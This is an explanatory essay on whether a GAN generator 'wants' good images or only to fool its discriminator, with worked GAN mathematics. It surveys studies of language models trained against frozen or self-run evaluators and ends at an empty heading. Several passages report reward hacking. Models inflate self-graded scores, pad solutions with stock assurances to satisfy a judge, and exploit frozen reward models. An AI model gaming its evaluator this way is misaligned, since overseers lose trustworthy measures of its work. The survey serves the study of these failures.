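# Attributing goals to one part of a larger system when its function depends on an opposing part

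## What does one half of an opposed pair want?

People explain what a thing does by attributing a goal to it, usually considering one thing at a time, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. This becomes difficult when the thing is part of a larger system and does useful work only because another part resists it. A prosecutor who pushes for conviction in every case serves justice reasonably well while a competent defence lawyer argues back. Without the defence, the same prosecutor, arguing in the same way, sends innocent people to prison. It is unclear whether to say that the prosecutor wanted justice or only ever wanted convictions. The prosecutor is a component, meaning one part of a system to which someone might ascribe a goal. The defence lawyer is the opposing part, whose activity resists the component and so shapes what it achieves. Together with the judge, the jury and the law,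 they make up the whole system.

Eli Tyre poses the problem with a pair of neural networks in *Eli's shortform feed*, a thread of short notes on the forum LessWrong. The generator makes images, the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns by fooling the discriminator. Tyre imagines being the generator and growing much stronger than the discriminator. In one sense the generator has succeeded, since it can now fool the discriminator at will, but it has also stopped making good images.

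### Two networks trained in turn

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, and compared its generator to counterfeiters and its discriminator to the police. In a later interview, Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow preferred to compare them to an artist and an art critic who looks only at realism.

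The generator turns random numbers into a picture, for example of a face. The discriminator takes in a picture, either real or generated, and outputs a probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two networks. The training program first holds the generator fixed and adjusts the discriminator's parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) so that it labels real and generated pictures more accurately. Then it holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator's parameters so that the discriminator gives generated pictures a higher probability of being real. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed several discriminator steps per generator step but used one in their experiments. The generator never receives real photographs, so it learns about faces only through the discriminator's responses to its pictures.

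In game theory, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The generator's policy is how it turns random numbers into pictures. Its parameters determine this, so *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) treats the parameters as the player's strategies. An objective is the quantity that training increases, or that a component or system behaves as if it were increasing. In the simplest version of the game, described in Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the two networks' objectives are the same number with opposite signs, so whatever one network gains, the other loses. An agent's best response is the policy that scores highest on its own objective, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others.

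The idealised game has an equilibrium where the generated pictures follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can do no better than output "one half" every time. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach it. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* warned that the proof depends on assumptions that fail for neural networks, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives much the same warning.

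Neither network's objective includes producing good images. Good images result from the equilibrium between the networks, and only because someone chose good photographs as the training data. Engineers still readily describe each network as having a goal. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) describes what the discriminator "wants" and gives the generator the contrasting goal of fooling it. This is harmless as shorthand. Tyre asks what happens to the shorthand when the balance between the networks breaks down.

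The generator can break down. Goodfellow and colleagues cautioned against training it too much without updating the discriminator, because it may start turning many different inputs into the same picture. The failure comes from further training against a discriminator that no longer keeps up, and the discriminator's absence alone doesn't cause it. Once training is over, the generator just maps numbers to faces, and a user can run it alone and still get the pictures it learned to produce. So if the generator "wants" anything in Tyre's story, the want belongs to the network together with the rule that is still adjusting it.

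### Tyre's two readings

We could say that the winning generator valued fooling the discriminator and got what it valued. Alternatively, we could say that it valued good images all along, with half of that value stored in the discriminator. In that case, the generator loses something when it easily beats a weak discriminator, because the win is a superstimulus, an exaggerated trigger that sets off a response better than the real thing does.

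Tyre is uncomfortable with both. Tyre finds the good-images reading "a little too Aristotelian", and it is hard to see where to stop applying it. Evolutionary thinkers distinguish a creature that aims to spread its genes from one that runs routines that happened to spread genes in the past. Humans are the second kind, which is why people who enjoy sex use contraception without feeling that they are defeating their own purpose. If the generator's real aim is whatever the surrounding process was pushing it towards, then by the same argument our real aim would seem to be spreading our genes, which hardly anyone believes about themselves.

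This doubt has some force, but less than it may seem to. The discriminator is a working part that opposes the generator in every round of training, so someone could count it as part of the system while leaving out a selection process that lies mostly in the past. But adding the discriminator isn't enough to make "good images" the goal, because its objective is to tell real pictures from generated ones, whatever the real ones show. One also has to add the photographs, and arguably the person who picked them. Paul Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives* treats the pair as a system with no explicitly defined goal, since the two parts optimise different things. The best description he can offer of the whole is that it produces samples it can't itself distinguish from the training data.

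Tyre worries that the fooling reading amounts to approving of wireheading. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* defines this as direct stimulation of an agent's reward mechanism in place of achieving the agent's goals in the world. The word comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves rather than seeking food. Someone who accepts the fooling reading might go on to say that their actual values are upticks in pleasure, that evolution gave them a brain that produces these only when they live well, and that they would be better off without that restriction. Tyre admits to some sympathy with this argument but is plainly uncomfortable with its conclusion.

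Language models can show the same pattern. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models on simple tasks and varied the source of the reward. When an outside measure set the reward for one-sentence summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When the model's own grade became the reward, reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was near 0.05. When the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, it still overrated its summaries, but by a smaller margin. The learning rule was the same throughout, but the conditions differed in whether anything outside the model limited its score. One can therefore ask of this model, as Tyre asks of the generator, whether it was ever trying to summarise.

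The generator's victory may not count as wireheading. Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* imagines an AI with the task of raising air pressure that builds small domes around the world's barometers and pumps air into them. This is wireheading because the people in charge cared about the atmosphere. Had they cared only about the barometer readings, the AI would have done its job. Calling something wireheading therefore assumes a goal that the agent has failed to serve. If the generator's goal was to fool the discriminator, it served that goal, and only the engineers failed to get what they wanted. The generator also never changes the discriminator's workings and only sends it pictures through the usual channel. In the terms of *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, this is closer to reward hacking, where an agent scores highly in a way the designers did not intend, than to tampering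 with the inputs of the reward function.

So the step from generators to people needs the extra premise that pleasure is to a person what fooling the discriminator is to the generator. Someone can accept that the generator's goal is to fool the discriminator and still reject that premise, but they must then say what a person's own objective is, if it isn't the signal that shaped the person's learning.

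### Evidence about a goal, or part of it

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "values". In a separate note, Tyre proposes dropping it almost everywhere because it covers too many things, including the incentives of a player in a formal game, a ranking of possible worlds, the preferences that someone's choices reveal, and the ideals that move a person to awe. In the formal-game sense, the generator's values are its payoffs. The last sense doesn't apply to it. But the human analogy is persuasive mostly because of the senses that go beyond payoffs.

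A part's surroundings may be evidence about its goals, or they may be part of what those goals consist of. Tyre remarks that if you took the generator out of the pair, you might not be able to tell what system it had belonged to, which is a point about evidence. This is probably too pessimistic for a finished generator, since you could see it turn noise into faces, but it is truer of the training rule, which doesn't involve faces. Tyre also suggests that part of human values may lie in the interaction between people and their environment, which is a claim about what the values are made of. The point about evidence doesn't establish this larger claim, just as a doctor's need for a blood test to find an infection doesn't show that the infection is partly outside the patient.

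*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* shows that an agent's evidence can fail to establish what its makers meant, even when there is a fact about what they meant. It analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from observations. Suppose its makers send a large reward to signal that the world is in a satisfactory state. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no later observation can refute this.

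When values consist partly of an agent's surroundings, there is no hidden fact inside the agent for better evidence to reveal. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Agency, goals, and perspective* reports an analogy from the philosopher Denis Walsh. A small insect can walk on water, a human sinks into it and has to swim, and for a blue whale it is a thin medium. Whether water is good for walking on is an objective matter, but only given both the water and the animal. Walsh holds that norms are like this. If goals are too, then examining the generator alone will never reveal whether its goal was to make good images, just as dissecting the insect without reference to water will not reveal that it walks on ponds.

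### Aims that stay fixed while their solutions move

A context-dependent objective is one whose best solution, or whose content, changes with the surroundings. A chess player who wants to win may choose sharp openings against a nervous opponent and quiet ones against a reckless one, so the best solution changes while the aim stays the same. With a six-year-old niece, the same player may change aims, from winning to keeping the game going as long as she is enjoying it.

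The boundary between fixed and changing aims is less sharp than the example suggests. "Beat adults, and keep the game going with children" is a clumsy but fixed aim, and one can rewrite any changing aim this way by adding enough clauses. Both descriptions fit the generator without any clumsiness. If "fool the discriminator" means fooling whichever discriminator it currently faces, the generator's aim stays the same throughout training. If it means fooling the particular network with its present parameters, the generator acquires a slightly new aim every time the discriminator learns. When the discriminator stops learning, we can say either that the generator keeps its old aim, which has become easy to meet, or that it is left with the last of a long series of aims, and nothing in the training process favours either description.

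### What a goal attribution is for

Which description to prefer depends partly on what one needs it to do, and people ask at least three things of a goal attribution.

People attribute a goal to a system to explain its behaviour. Suppose that halfway through training, the generator starts putting matching reflections in both eyes of its faces. "It is trying to fool the discriminator" explains this well if the discriminator had begun to reject faces without them. "It is trying to make good images" also explains it, but less well, because it doesn't account for the eyes improving before the ears.

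People also want a goal attribution to predict behaviour under changed conditions. Suppose an engineer freezes the discriminator and keeps training the generator. If the generator's aim is to fool the discriminator, its images should drift towards whatever the frozen network accepts, realistic or not. If its aim is to make good images, there should be no drift, unless one adds that half of the aim was in the discriminator, in which case the prediction comes entirely from that addition. The need for prediction is pressing in AI safety. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* observes that deceptive alignment (an AI's behaving well under training while it has other aims) would lie in how components interact rather than in any single component, so someone who checked the components one by one could pass them all and miss it.

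Finally, people want to use a goal attribution to decide what to protect. If the generator values fooling its partner, then weakening the partner is the kindest thing to do for it. If it values good images, its partner needs to stay strong. Nobody owes a generator kindness, so only the engineer's interests matter, and the engineer already knows them. People's own interests do count, and Tyre's human example, the sense of community that scarcity and danger bring out, is troubling because removing the hardship looked like a clear benefit.

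An attribution can do well at one of these jobs and badly at another, which is one reason why four different answers to Tyre's question all have something going for them:

- The goal belongs to the component, so the generator is after fooling the discriminator, and good images are a by-product of its having a capable opponent.
- The goal belongs to the whole system, so "making good images" is true, if it is true of anything, of the two networks and the training data together.
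- The goal comes from selection or design, so the generator's purpose is whatever its makers, or the process that shaped it, kept it for, even when it fails at that.
- The answer depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent, so a claim about what the generator wants is incomplete until someone says what counts as part of it.

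## The generator's target when the discriminator learns and when it is frozen

All four answers have to fit the same facts about what training does to the generator. These facts are fairly exact because Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the game as a formula and solved it under idealised conditions. Under this formula, training moves the generator's output towards the photographs while the discriminator keeps learning, but can move it past them and away again if the discriminator stops.

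### Against a discriminator that keeps up

Let p(x) be the probability of picture x among the real photographs, g(x) its probability among the generator's pictures, and D(x) the discriminator's estimate that x is real. The value function of the game is

V = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated pictures

with natural logarithms. Training the discriminator raises V, which approaches zero as real pictures score near 1 and generated ones near 0. Training the generator lowers V. The generator can't affect how the real pictures score, so its own loss is just the average over generated pictures, and this loss falls as those pictures earn higher scores.

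Now hold the generator fixed and look for the best discriminator. Each picture contributes p(x) log D(x) + g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. The slope of this expression in D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − g(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero at exactly one score:

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

The score compares how often a picture appears among the photographs and in the generator's output, so a picture that appears three times as often among the photographs should score 0.75. Even an entirely convincing picture can score low if the generator produces it too often.

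Putting these scores back into V leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator. Let m(x) be the average of p(x) and g(x). The best score is then p(x)/2m(x), and one minus it is g(x)/2m(x), so each logarithm splits into −log 2 and a comparison with m:

V = −log 4 + average of log(p(x)/m(x)) over real pictures + average of log(g(x)/m(x)) over generated pictures

Both remaining averages are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Half their sum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the photographs and the generated pictures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.693, as *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes.

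A generator always paired with the best possible discriminator could therefore lower V only by making its output more like the photographs. Under these conditions, "it is trying to match the data" and "it is trying to fool the discriminator" are equivalent, which is largely why treating the pair as one agent is appealing.

The conditions are demanding, because the discriminator has to be free to give any score to any picture and has to reach its optimum after every change in the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues also recommended that, in practice, the generator be trained to maximize log D(x) instead of minimizing log(1 − D(x)). Early in training, the generator's pictures are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and log(1 − D(x)) is then almost flat and gives the generator little to learn from. Maximizing log D(x) has the same fixed point but a steeper slope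 at this stage. So the choice of formula for the generator's objective is partly a matter of engineering convenience.

### Against a frozen discriminator

If the discriminator stops learning, D(x) gives each picture a fixed score, and the generator's loss becomes the average of a fixed function over its output. That function is lowest where the score is highest, so the generator's best response is to produce only the highest-scoring picture, or any mixture of pictures that tie for the highest score, and the loss does not reward variety. The alternative loss has the same best response, since log D(x) is also highest for the highest-scoring picture.

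Suppose, for example, that only three pictures are possible, A, B and C. They make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the photographs, while the generator produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The best discriminator scores A at 0.5/0.7 = 0.714, B at 0.5 and C at 0.2/0.7 = 0.286. The generator's loss is −0.627, and its divergence from the data is 0.066 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The scores are then frozen, and the generator shifts its output towards A, taking first from C and then from B.

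| Generator's output (A, B, C) | Loss against the frozen discriminator | Loss once the discriminator has caught up | Divergence from the data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −0.627 | −0.627 | 0.066 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | −0.718 | −0.664 | 0.030 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.902 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | −1.085 | −0.585 | 0.078 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −1.253 | −0.405 | 0.216 |

When the discriminator is frozen, training moves the generator to an exact match with the photographs and then past it. The generator's loss is lower when it produces only A (−1.253) than when it reproduces the data exactly (−0.902), although the divergence is by then more than three times what it was at the start. If the discriminator is retrained to its best response after each change, the loss is lowest at the exact match, and overshooting raises it.

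When the discriminator responds to the collapsed generator, A's score drops to 0.5/1.5 = 0.333, because A is now twice as common in the generated pictures as in the photographs. B and C rise to 1, since only the photographs contain them. The generator's loss increases from −1.253 to −0.405, which is worse than where it began. If the generator again moves as far as it can against these new scores, it stops producing A. Producing only B gives a divergence of 0.342 nats, and producing only C gives 0.423. The discriminator then lowers the score of whichever one the generator chose, and the cycle repeats.

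Two points from the table bear on Tyre's puzzle. First, a generator that is matching the data and one that is exploiting this particular discriminator move in the same direction up to the third row, and diverge only after the generator passes the point where it matches the data. Second, freezing is a matter of degree. Even in ordinary training, the discriminator is fixed during each of the generator's steps, and good images depend on those steps being short enough, and the discriminator's updates frequent enough, that the generator never gets far past that point.

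### Between the two

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes a training method between these extremes. Before each generator update, the program simulates K further learning steps of the discriminator. It then adjusts the generator to do well against the resulting discriminator, accounting for how changes to the generator would alter the simulated steps. This is ordinary training when K is zero, and it approaches training against a discriminator that is always optimal as K grows without limit.

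Unrolling helps because it includes the discriminator's reaction. An ordinary update uses only the effect of the generator's pictures on the current scores, and Metz and colleagues describe each such update as a partial collapse onto the top-scoring point. An unrolled update also accounts for the fall in A's score as the generator piles more output onto A. Giving the discriminator extra real updates between generator updates instead makes the scores more current but still leaves the reaction out. If the discriminator reached its optimum each time, this omission would do no harm, because at an optimum a tiny change in the discriminator makes no difference to V. That is why the first steps in the table go the right way even though the scores are frozen.

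The simplest experiment used data that formed eight clusters arranged in a circle. An ordinary generator put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved round the circle without settling, much like the chase between A, B and C. A generator trained with ten unrolled steps spread over all eight clusters. Another experiment used a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of picture, made by stacking three handwritten digits. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, an ordinary generator covered about 31 of the 1,000 kinds on average, and one trained with ten unrolled steps covered about 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the averages were 628 and 817, though a generator trained with a single unrolled step averaged 524, fewer than the ordinary one.

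These small discriminators resemble Tyre's case of a generator that outgrows its discriminator. Metz and colleagues remark that in practice the discriminator more often overpowers the generator. Their comparison bears on the question of goals because the generators had the same design and faced the same data and the same kind of discriminator. The program differed only in how far ahead it simulated the discriminator's learning, and this changed what it trained the generator to do.

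### What the discriminator contains at equilibrium

Tyre's good-images reading, on which the discriminator stores half of the generator's value, has a problem at equilibrium, where the images are best. The discriminator then scores every picture one half, and against those scores every possible generator, including one that produces only C, gets the same loss of log ½, or −0.693. The scores therefore don't favor good images over bad ones.

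Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, explained why the generator and discriminator can be stable together even though the generator isn't stable by itself. When the discriminator's scores are flat, nothing pushes the generator back if it drifts. But if the discriminator is still learning, it responds to the drift by giving higher scores to whatever the generator now underproduces. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, under conditions some of which they call fairly strong, a pair that starts close enough to the equilibrium returns to it.

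Tyre's reading has some support, because the theory fixes the scores only for pictures that occur in the data or in the generator's output. A discriminator that can no longer tell generated faces from photographs might still reject television static, and its inner layers may keep features that would help it learn quickly again. It can therefore retain some information about what faces look like. But the formula doesn't require it to, and that information won't correct a generator that is drifting among realistic faces. That correction comes from the photographs, and it reaches the generator only because the discriminator keeps learning from them.

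The same mathematics holds for text. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) studies a small "student" language model that learns to imitate a stronger "teacher" by earning high scores from a discriminator that compares their answers. It proves that an answer's ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability of giving it to the student's, plus a constant that depends only on the question. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The ideal discriminator then scores A higher than B by log 16, or 2.77. If the student matches the teacher's proportions, the two scores are equal. If it overshoots to 95% A, B scores higher by 1.56, although neither answer has changed.

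A discriminator that keeps learning can also forget what it learned earlier. Ma and colleagues describe a student that stops making up facts for a while and starts refusing to answer. The discriminator, which sees only the latest answers, then gets little training on made-up facts, and the student may go back to them. To prevent this, they drew half of the discriminator's comparisons from a store of the student's recent answers. In the example with A and B, a store split evenly between the two shrinks the gap from 2.77 to 2.01, so the discriminator reacts less strongly to the student's latest habits. Adding stored answers to the discriminator's training was the only change, and it gave a modest improvement of 1 to 2 percentage points in the student's results over using fresh answers alone.

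### Frozen and learning evaluators since GANs

Diffusion models largely replaced GANs in image generation in the early 2020s. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A diffusion model typically learns by predicting the noise that a program has added to real pictures, so its target is fixed and it needs no opponent. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, date the heyday of adversarial generation to 2014–2020 and say it has largely fallen out of favour since.

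The question of whether the opponent is frozen or learning still arises with language models. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the evaluator is itself a trained network, developers call it a reward model. They usually train it once and then freeze it, so the language model is in the same position as a generator trained against a frozen discriminator.

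*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing Tyre's scenario directly. Chi, Wu and colleagues trained student models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using the kind of discriminator that Ma and colleagues later modified. In one condition, the discriminator kept learning alongside the student. In the other, they trained the discriminator on a fixed student's answers and froze it before the student began learning from its scores. After about 300 steps, the student with the frozen discriminator was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far from the teacher's style. The student with the learning discriminator showed no such drift over thousands of steps. The two discriminators also differed in their earlier training, and the measure of failure was mainly length, but the result is in the direction that the GAN mathematics predicts.

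In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) found a similar collapse in mathematics, where correctness is easier to measure. Their reward model received a problem, the correct answer and a model's solution, and classified the solution as right or wrong. Before the experiment, it classified 89% of cases correctly on a separate test. When they froze it and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against it, accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the reward rose to nearly its maximum of 1. The model had solved 74% of a set of grade-school problems before any of this training, but solved only 31% by the end. When the reward model kept learning, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the trained model solved 77% of the same problems by the end.

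The reward model's updates in *Cooper* relied on outside information. For each problem, a simple rule-based program picked out a solution whose final answer matched the correct one, and another language model rewrote that solution to make it wrong. The reward model then learned to score the original above the rewrite. Its accuracy on the separate test stayed around 89.7%, so by that measure it was no more accurate than the frozen one. It presumably improved on the solutions the generator was using to exploit it, which a general test would rarely contain.

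The same experiment included a fixed evaluator that did not fail. When Hong and colleagues used the rule-based program alone as the reward, the model averaged 57.5% over five tests, against 58.0% with the learning reward model. The program missed 37% of correct solutions in one check, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, so the model was rewarded for few wrong answers. An opposing part therefore doesn't have to learn if the component can't exploit its mistakes. The frozen discriminator in the table failed because its highest score marked a place where the generator could do harm by going too far.

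An evaluator can also fail to help if its training stops while the generator's continues. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the network that checked a model's answers lowered results on all five benchmarks, and the checker's error rate rose as the model's answers moved beyond what the checker had learned to judge.

Wu and colleagues trained a model to play chords under a live melody without seeing the next note. Its reward came from fixed rules and from fixed networks that scored how well the chords and melody fit together. The model learned to repeat a few safe chords. One musician complained that an earlier system of this type "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Wu and colleagues then added a discriminator that learned to tell the model's chord sequences from human-composed ones. On held-out melodies from the same collections, a measure of chord variety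 rose from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the human compositions, and the melody note belonged to the chord slightly more often (49.7% of the time, up from 47.6%). Twelve musicians who played with the new system rated it above the earlier one for speed of adaptation and their sense of control, though the earlier system had also been trained on less varied data.

This compares fixed rewards with and without a learning discriminator, so it doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. It does show that a few updates may be enough. After a warm-up, the program updated the discriminator only when the model had been scoring well against it, 67 times in total over 1,000 updates of the model. The discriminator also wasn't enough on its own. When Wu and colleagues removed the fixed rules, the model learned to produce sequences that weren't valid chords, and when they doubled the weight on the discriminator's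 score, the fit with the melody fell to 0.456.

### Learning evaluators that lose touch with the truth

In a GAN, the discriminator's updates always include real photographs. Without such contact with real data, an evaluator's continued learning offers little protection against exploitation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a four-billion-parameter language model solve grade-school word problems and then judge its own solutions. They asked the model, with its current parameters, whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "yes". At first this worked about as well as training with an answer key, and accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions became full of stock assurances that the answer must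 be right.

Averaging the model's judgement with those of three other, frozen models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model found phrasings that most of the judges accepted. Putting the true answer into some of the evaluation prompts worked much better. With true answers in 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these few cases anchor the evaluator's judgement of correctness. The logarithmic reward may also help, because a confident "no" lowers it far more than a confident "yes" can raise it. The model presumably also can't predict which problems will be evaluated with the true answer, so bluffing is risky on all of them.

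A small amount of outside data won't always be enough. Hong and colleagues' frozen reward model was given the correct answer to every problem, and the model being trained still learned to exploit it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered, but together they suggest that outside data has to affect the scores in the cases the component is exploiting.

The opposition can disappear when one model plays both roles. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one network writes the answers and verifies them, so training can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the verifier more lenient, and the objective doesn't favour better answers. In the naive version, the network's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by roughly 19 points over 400 steps. *$V_1$* (2026) describes training one model to write programs and judge them, with real tests determining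 whether the judgements are right. The model may then write worse programs, because an obviously broken program is easy to judge correctly and so earns a high reward for judging. Real tests still check the judgements, but the writer no longer has to get past a judge whose objective conflicts with its own.

Separate parts can also settle on the same mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), counts this convergence on shared blind spots among the main causes of reward hacking. *False Frontiers*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), measured it in a system where a proposer reads documents and writes questions with answers, and a solver learns from them. The program rewards the proposer for new questions on which one to four of the solver's five attempts match the proposer's answer, with the highest reward for a single match. This puts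 the two partly at odds, because the proposer gains when most of the solver's answers differ from its own.

Neither the proposer nor the solver has access to the correct answers. After training, Chen and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, check the saved answers against the documents. In the first of three rounds, the proposer and solver gave the same wrong answer in 0.4% of cases for a smaller model and 0.3% for a larger one. By the third round, the figures were 6.1% and 8.8%. The system's internal measure of agreement had also risen, which made training appear to be working. Chen and colleagues call this agreement on wrong answers "co-cheating", and say the term implies no intentional coordination. When a document yields a wrong answer, the solver learns the mistake and repeats it on the next question from that document, and the match counts in the proposer's favour.

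Error rates fell to 3.0% and 3.7% when the documents were split into two groups and a solver that had learned from one group scored the questions from the other. Using a separate scoring solver that had learned from the same documents didn't help, with error rates of 6.4% and 8.7%. The split worked because the scoring solver hadn't learned the mistakes it was supposed to catch.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a pair trained without outside answers does not always go wrong. The paper starts from a method in which a model answers a problem many times and earns reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 95% to about 80% during training, as the model's answers grew more uniform and the model grew more confident in its errors. *CoVerRL* also trains the same model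 as a verifier, which learns to accept solutions that reach the most common answer and reject those that reach the rarest one. Problems are dropped if the verifier rejects most of the solutions behind the common answer. With these changes, the share of correct rewards stayed above 90%, and the verifier's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 56% to 81%. The method works because the most common answer is right more often than the rarest one. This was likely here, since about three-quarters of the common answers were right at the start, but on problems that the model usually gets wrong, the verifier would be learning from bad examples.

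## The view that the goal belongs to the component

In most of these failures, the component kept raising its score after higher scores no longer matched what the engineers wanted. The simplest explanation is that the score was the component's goal from the start. On this view, a component's goal is whatever its own behaviour tracks. The generator's behaviour tracks the discriminator's score, so good images were a by-product of training against a discriminator that accepted few poor ones.

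The main advantage of this view is that it correctly predicts the drift that follows when engineers freeze the discriminator or, as Hong and colleagues did, the reward model. The prediction is incomplete, because knowing that the component will raise its score isn't enough to predict which pictures will appear. You also need to know which ones the discriminator scores highly. This probably doesn't weaken the view much. The aim of opening a door belongs to the locksmith, even though you can't predict which tool she will use until you have seen the lock.

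### Taste buds and screwdrivers

The best-known argument for attributing goals to the component comes from evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that an organism carries out the routines evolution left it with rather than working out what would spread its genes. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and a taste for them kept people alive. Human taste buds haven't changed since, but ice cream is now cheap and the same taste does harm. A person deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie only if they were starving.

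Yudkowsky's essay also separates four things that people conflate when they use the word "purpose". A screwdriver's cause is an idea in a designer's mind, and its shape is the metal and the handle. Its consequence may be a driven screw or, if the blade slips, a cut hand. Its meaning depends on who is holding it, since a murderer may use it as a weapon and a child as a chisel. Of the four, only the shape is in the screwdriver. For the generator, the engineers' plan is likewise part of its cause, and the value people place on realistic faces is part of its meaning. Someone who says that the generator itself aimed to produce good images is treating one of these as if it were inside the network.

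To find out whether something pursues a result or merely tends to produce it, we can change how its actions lead to the result and see whether its behaviour adjusts. A chess program does adjust, since it calculates a new move to suit the new position if you move a piece, whereas sugar still tastes sweet to us if it becomes harmful. This difference matters because one might object that executing adaptations is how an organism works and maximising fitness is why it works that way, so both descriptions can hold, just as a chess program can execute instructions and also try to win.

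By this standard, a finished generator is an adaptation-executer. Its parameters no longer change, so it will turn random numbers into faces whatever anyone now rewards. A generator still in training, by contrast, changes its output whenever the scores change. Tyre's story is about a generator in training, while Tyre's doubt about evolution concerns creatures with largely inherited drives, so the analogy between them is weaker than it seems.

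### Systems that would have acted differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) formalised this idea by proposing that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any plug could, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

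The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. Going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time.

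The example has two kinds of variable. The ordinary variables describe what happens on a single run: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it reaches, and whether it gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on the others. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for its choice, the 0.75 for its position, and the 0.9 for the cheese. The difference matters if the mouse plays many times and learns only from earlier runs. If the experimenter moves the mouse by hand on one run, that changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse can't prepare for it. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time from now on, that changes a mechanism, and a mouse that learns will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese's placement doesn't change but the ice now reverses its steps three times out of four. If both mechanisms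 change, it should go right again.

Kenton and colleagues use experiments like these to find the agents in a system without assuming what they are. The experimenter holds every variable fixed except two, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. Doing this for every pair produces a map of which variables influence which. In the map for the mouse example, the decision rule responds to both how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is.

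This isn't yet enough to identify a goal, since the mouse responds to the ice only because of the cheese. So the experimenter also cuts connections:

- To find out whether the mouse's position matters to it for its own sake, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, so position was only a means.
- Nothing in the model lies downstream of getting the cheese, so there is nothing to cut there, and the mouse goes on adjusting to the cheese's location.
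- To check that the mouse adjusts for the sake of what its choice brings about, the experimenter disconnects the choice from the mouse's movement. The mouse then stops adjusting to the cheese as well.

The algorithm therefore labels the choice of direction a decision and the cheese a utility, meaning the thing the decision serves. Kenton and colleagues proved that the method recovers the right structure under several assumptions. Trained networks only roughly meet the two most demanding ones, which are that every agent plays a best response in every situation and that the experimenter can alter any mechanism in a way the agent can learn about.

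The definition also implies, perhaps oddly, that a trained policy whose parameters no longer change generally isn't an agent, because it won't adapt when its actions start having different effects. The training process is an agent, since it would have produced a different policy if the actions had had different effects. Similarly, a thermostat counts as an agent only together with its makers. The goal therefore belongs to the network together with whatever adjusts it.

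### An actor and its critic

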